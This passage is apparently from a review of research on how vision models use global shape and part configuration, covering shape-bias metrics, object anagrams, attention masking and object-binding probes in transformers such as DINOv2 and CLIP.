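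Other experiments disturbed the shape itself. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) kept an object's local features but disrupted its overall shape. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. This made recognition harder for people but not for the networks. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object that the flip has no effect on symmetrical shapes, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in layout.

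### What a shape score leaves out

Researchers usually summarise the texture experiments in one number. If a model names the shape in $n_s$ pictures and the texture in $n_t$, its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% accuracy on shapes and 2% on textures has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one with 80% and 20%. A model can also raise its shape bias by getting worse at textures. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* proposes a correction, the square root of the product of shape bias and accuracy on shapes. This gives $\sqrt{0.8\times0.08}\approx0.25$ for the weak model and $\sqrt{0.8\times0.8}=0.8$ for the strong one.

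The pictures also have faults. Kim and colleagues found that when convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. Shape bias leaves out the other cases, about three quarters of the total, in which the networks named neither. The borrowed texture also covers the background. When Doshi and colleagues removed it from the background and left the object unchanged, shape bias rose across a wide range of models by about as much as it does after training on repainted pictures.

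Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one cue at a time in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. To disturb shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy with a 3 × 3 grid but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. It kept 80% when they smoothed away texture. The network evidently depends on local shapes more than on texture, and keeps most of its accuracy without the overall layout. With the 6 × 6 grid, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%.

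Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Such pictures may contain several local cues that are each enough for the right answer, which would make the overall layout look less important than it is.

These results are all consistent with the wheel and window weights in InceptionV1, because "shape" can mean a curve, the outline of an ear or the position of wheels under windows, and only the last is a relation between parts. A model could therefore get a perfect shape bias using only pieces of outline.

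### Sixteen pieces, two animals

A shuffled picture usually depicts nothing, so a model may fail on it because of the broken edges between pieces. Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem with object anagrams. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, to show a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. At every step, the generator estimated the noise twice, once for the wolf with the pieces in their original places and once for the elephant with the pieces rearranged. The researchers then put the second estimate's pieces back and added the two:

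$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z)+\Pi^{-1}\,\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi z)$$

Here $z$ is the unfinished picture, $\Pi$ rearranges its pieces and $\Pi^{-1}$ undoes the rearrangement. Each step therefore moves the picture towards a wolf in one layout and an elephant in the other. The prompts specified black paint on a grey background so that colour would not reveal the animal.

There are nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals. For $N$ pairs, the configural shape score is

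$$\text{CSS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

where $f$ is the model's answer, $y$ the right one, and the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that considered only which pieces were present would do even worse. It would give both pictures the same name, so it could be right about one of them at most, and its score would be 0 even if it named half of all the pictures correctly.

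The human experiment used 72 pairs, and each of the models' published scores is consistent with a whole number of pairs out of 72. The table lists a few of the 86 models.

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures and text | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures alone | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | pictures and class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
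| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | pictures and class labels | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | pictures and class labels | 41.4% | 2.8% | 2 |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learns to match pictures with text. The SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the supervised ViT-B/16 have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the SigLIP model solved more than three times as many anagrams. With 72 pairs, the sampling error is about ±5 percentage points, so this gap is far too large to be due to chance, although smaller differences between models mean little. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best models scored close to human participants, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second before choosing from nine icons.

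The BagNets test whether a model could solve the anagrams from small features formed where two pieces meet, without using the overall layout. BagNet's patches straddle these seams, yet its scores are close to chance, which rules out shortcuts that fit within 33 pixels. Because each piece is 64 pixels wide, a model could still succeed by recognising a larger feature, such as a tusk across two neighbouring pieces, without taking in the whole animal.

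Training methods that raise shape bias hardly affected the configural score. These included training on repainted pictures or pictures altered to fool the network, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their output. Across all 86 models, shape bias and the configural score correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. The configural score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. For example, its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias.

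A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a network trained on photographs may be poor at recognising black paintings, whereas unfamiliarity with the style can't help it name both animals in a pair. If a model's errors on the two pictures of a pair were independent, its score would be the square of its accuracy on single pictures, and a score of 23.6% would correspond to naming about 49% of them. A model that uses layout but recognises this style poorly could get that score. Testing the same models on paintings in this style that aren't anagrams would distinguish difficulty with the style from failure to use layout.

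### How far attention has to reach

Restricting a vision transformer's attention can show how far apart the relevant patches are. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side. In one layer at a time, they let each patch attend only to patches within a distance $r$, counted in steps along rows and columns, or only to patches farther away than $r$. They tried $r=1$ and $r=2$ and left the class token unrestricted.

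Restricting attention to nearby patches sharply lowered the configural score, but only in the middle layers. Restricting it to distant patches made little or no difference in any layer. In the supervised ViT-B/16, which has a low configural score, restricting attention to nearby patches lowered the score less. Doshi and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 needs attention links longer than two patches and that it relates distant regions mostly in its middle layers.

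The comparison is lopsided, however. Within two steps of a patch there are at most

$$1+4+8=13$$

patches including itself, out of 256. Confining attention to near patches therefore removes at least 243 possible sources, while confining it to distant ones removes 13 at most. Some of the difference may come from how much information the model loses, regardless of distance. Letting each patch attend to 13 patches chosen at random from the whole picture would be a useful control.

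Two patches also span only 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram piece. The masks show that links within that range aren't enough, but the necessary links might join neighbouring pieces rather than opposite ends of the animal. Repeating the test with larger radii would show how far the links have to extend.

In another measurement, which also covers models without attention, Doshi and colleagues compared how similarly a model represents two pictures made from the same pieces with how similarly it represents two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a transformer that scored 77.8%, the pictures with the same pieces were more alike. The animal began to affect similarity just past the middle layers, and shared pieces had no effect by the last layers. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the larger effect throughout the network. A model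 that correctly identifies both animals must separate them somewhere, so the last-layer result partly follows from the score. The location of the change within the network is more informative.

### Pieces that are not parts

Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test concerns the configuration of whole objects and doesn't directly examine how objects are composed from parts. The same square piece of an anagram might contain a wolf's ear in one picture and part of an elephant's foot in the other. The two pictures therefore use the same pieces to form different parts, rather than showing the same parts in two arrangements.

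A model could therefore score well by recognising the animal's overall outline, without representing an ear or a leg separately. In terms of the four tests, a high score is strong evidence that the model is sensitive to arrangement, but it doesn't show whether the model assembles the animal from part detectors, or how strictly it requires parts to be in their usual places. A model might tell the wolf from the elephant and still answer "elephant" for an elephant with its trunk on its back, because none of the nine categories fits better.

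Testing whether a model uses the relations between parts would require pictures in which the parts are recognisable but in the wrong places. It is harder to make such a test fair, because a model that still answers "car" when shown a car with wheels on its roof may be giving the best label available, as a person would. The size of the drop in the "car" score would be more informative than the label.

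### Which patches belong together

Arrangement is only useful for recognising a car if the parts belong to the same car. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether transformers represent this. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a frozen model's activations, to judge whether two patches lie on the same object. For patches with activation vectors $x$ and $y$, their best probe calculates

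$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma\big(x^{\top}Wy+b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the probe learns the matrix $W$ and constant $b$.

Li and colleagues found that probes that multiplied two patches' values did much better than probes that only added them. To see why, suppose one coordinate is +1 on every patch of a car and −1 on every patch of a truck. Multiplying two patches' values gives +1 if they belong to the same vehicle and −1 if they don't. Adding them gives +2 for two car patches, −2 for two truck patches and 0 for one of each, so no single threshold on the sum separates "same" from "different". Attention also compares patches by multiplying their vectors, so a model could use a signal in this form.

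Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table shows how many of that baseline's errors each probe removed.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
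| Masked autoencoder ViT-L | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

Since these models have similar architectures, the differences suggest that training determines how strongly they represent which patches belong together.

A probe might group patches correctly by recognising kinds of object, because a patch of dog and a patch of chair can't belong to the same object. To check this, Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers, it increasingly separated the vehicles from one another, including the identical cars. In later layers, it grouped all the cars together again. Each patch's position also became harder to decode in the deeper layers, which may be why identical objects merge there.

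If the stray truck wheel from the toy example appeared in such a picture, the middle layers, unlike unit A, might well contain a signal that the wheel belongs with the truck. But a probe can read information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the signal. They used the probe's matrix to estimate the part of each patch's activation that encodes the grouping, then shuffled that part among the patches of layer 18.

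The researchers measured the effect by training new output layers to outline objects. The mean IoU for labelling regions by kind of object fell from 44.1% to 39.2%, and the score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The relative loss was larger for individual objects (20% against 11%), as expected if the signal separates one car from another. The model's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When the researchers instead gave each patch the average signal of its true object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

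These changes are consistent with the model using the grouping signal, but shuffling any large component of the activations might do similar harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume grouping can be cleanly separated from other features, and that they haven't established a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks. A more specific test would give the truck's wheel the car's grouping signal and measure whether the "car" score rises.

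### A signal that fades with distance

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could reach high accuracy without linking the far ends of an object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the signal changes with the distance $d$ between patches and fitted the curve

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

In DINOv3, on a collection of everyday photographs (COCO), the probe's probability that two patches of one object belonged together fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The fitted length $\lambda$, the distance over which the fading part of the signal drops to 37% of its value, was about 5.5 patches, and the constant $c$ was about 0.43. CLIP showed a similar decline.

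The decline was nearly the same for objects of different sizes and appeared with three types of probe. Singal takes this as evidence that the decline belongs to the model's representation. But all three probes were trained on the same kind of pairs, in which nearby patches would more often have come from the same object. A probe that can read position from the activations could learn to use distance as a clue. Training it on pairs matched for distance would show how much of the decline remains.

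Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changed this gap. Using simple similarity between activation vectors instead of the probe gave a gap of only about 5 or 6 points. If a car is next to another vehicle, the other vehicle's wheels should therefore be easier to assign correctly when it is a truck than when it is another car.

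The probe linked a patch on a part, such as the handle of a mug, to a patch elsewhere on the mug as often as it linked two patches of the mug's body. It correctly identified the patches as belonging to the same object, but didn't distinguish the handle from the rest of the mug. GLOM has a separate vector for each level, so two patches could have matching vectors for the mug and different vectors for the handle. Because the probe was trained only on whole objects, this result doesn't show that the model lacks part-level grouping. A second probe trained on the outlines of parts could test for it.

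### Attention heads that follow a contour

How a model works out which patches belong together is less clear, but Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, found that continuous outlines contribute. People tend to see a smoothly continuing line as part of one object. To test whether models do the same, Tartaglini and Lepori drew two identical coloured blobs side by side and trained probes to judge whether two patches belonged to the same blob. They then rotated the patches or shuffled their positions, which broke the outline but kept the colours. For DINOv2, the best accuracy was 98.7% with intact blobs and 87.2% with broken ones. The outline therefore helps, but much of the accuracy comes from other cues, such as proximity.

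They looked for attention heads that respond to the outline by comparing two conditions. In one, a patch on the blob's edge continued the line from its neighbours. In the other, they rotated that patch so that the line broke. Each head's score was

$$S=\frac{\text{attention from neighbours, line continuous}}{\text{attention from neighbours, line broken}}$$

with a minimum of 1. A score of 8 means that neighbours attend to the patch eight times as strongly when it completes the line. Heads with high scores appeared in all the trained models, mostly in the first four layers, and largely the same heads scored highly on open curves and on objects from ImageNet.

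When Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the outputs of the top five heads with their averages, probe accuracy typically fell more for intact blobs than for broken ones in at least one layer of each model. Replacing random sets of heads usually had a less selective effect. The researchers call this evidence somewhat preliminary, partly because many models have more than five such heads. The experiment still goes beyond probing because it connects a grouping signal to components that help produce it.

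Their results for masked autoencoders also differ from those on photographs. On photographs, Li and colleagues could barely read a grouping signal from one, and Singal's probe was near chance. On intact blobs, a smaller masked autoencoder reached 99.0%, the highest of the seven models. Following a contour may be enough to group the patches of a blob, which has one colour and one outline, but not those of a photographed car, which has many internal edges. A weak signal on photographs therefore doesn't mean that a model can't group patches.

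Related probes separate an object from its background. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained such probes on photographs for 25 transformers, then tested them on images with the object and background filled with random textures or colours. Most probes still worked well, so the models probably don't separate objects only by matching textures. The probes also tended to pick out regions that were surrounded or convex. However, the distinction between object and background is coarser than binding, because a car and the truck beside it could both count as foreground.

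### From circuits to scores

Because models differ so much, a circuit in one is limited evidence about another. The best-documented layouts are in InceptionV1. DINOv2 has a different architecture, training objective and set of training images, and even two ViT-B/16 models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy differ by 39 anagrams out of 72. Finding windows above wheels in InceptionV1's weights is therefore no evidence that DINOv2 stores a car's layout, let alone in the same way.

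InceptionV1 has units whose weights specify where parts go, yet ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the same labels, solved only 12 anagrams. The two networks may differ, but both results could also hold for a single network. For example, a class score might add 4 points of local evidence and 1 point from a unit that requires the right layout. Rearranging the parts lowers the score from 5 to 4, and the class still wins if the next-highest class scores 3. The network would then have a layout in its weights that seldom decided its answer, so reading the circuit could reveal the layout even though a test based only on the final answer would miss it.

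The high-scoring transformers' answers depend on layout, but the circuits traced in DINOv2 and CLIP with sparse features don't explain how, because the tracing method adds up contributions across patches. The position features in those circuits could contribute to this dependence, though nobody has tested them on anagrams. *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract on the same anagram test, examines how high-scoring models process configuration.

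Anagrams would also provide the picture pairs that Vi-CD needs to trace connections that carry information about layout, since a wolf image and its elephant partner have the same local content in different places. A researcher could then check whether those connections lie in the middle layers, where the attention masks did the most harm.
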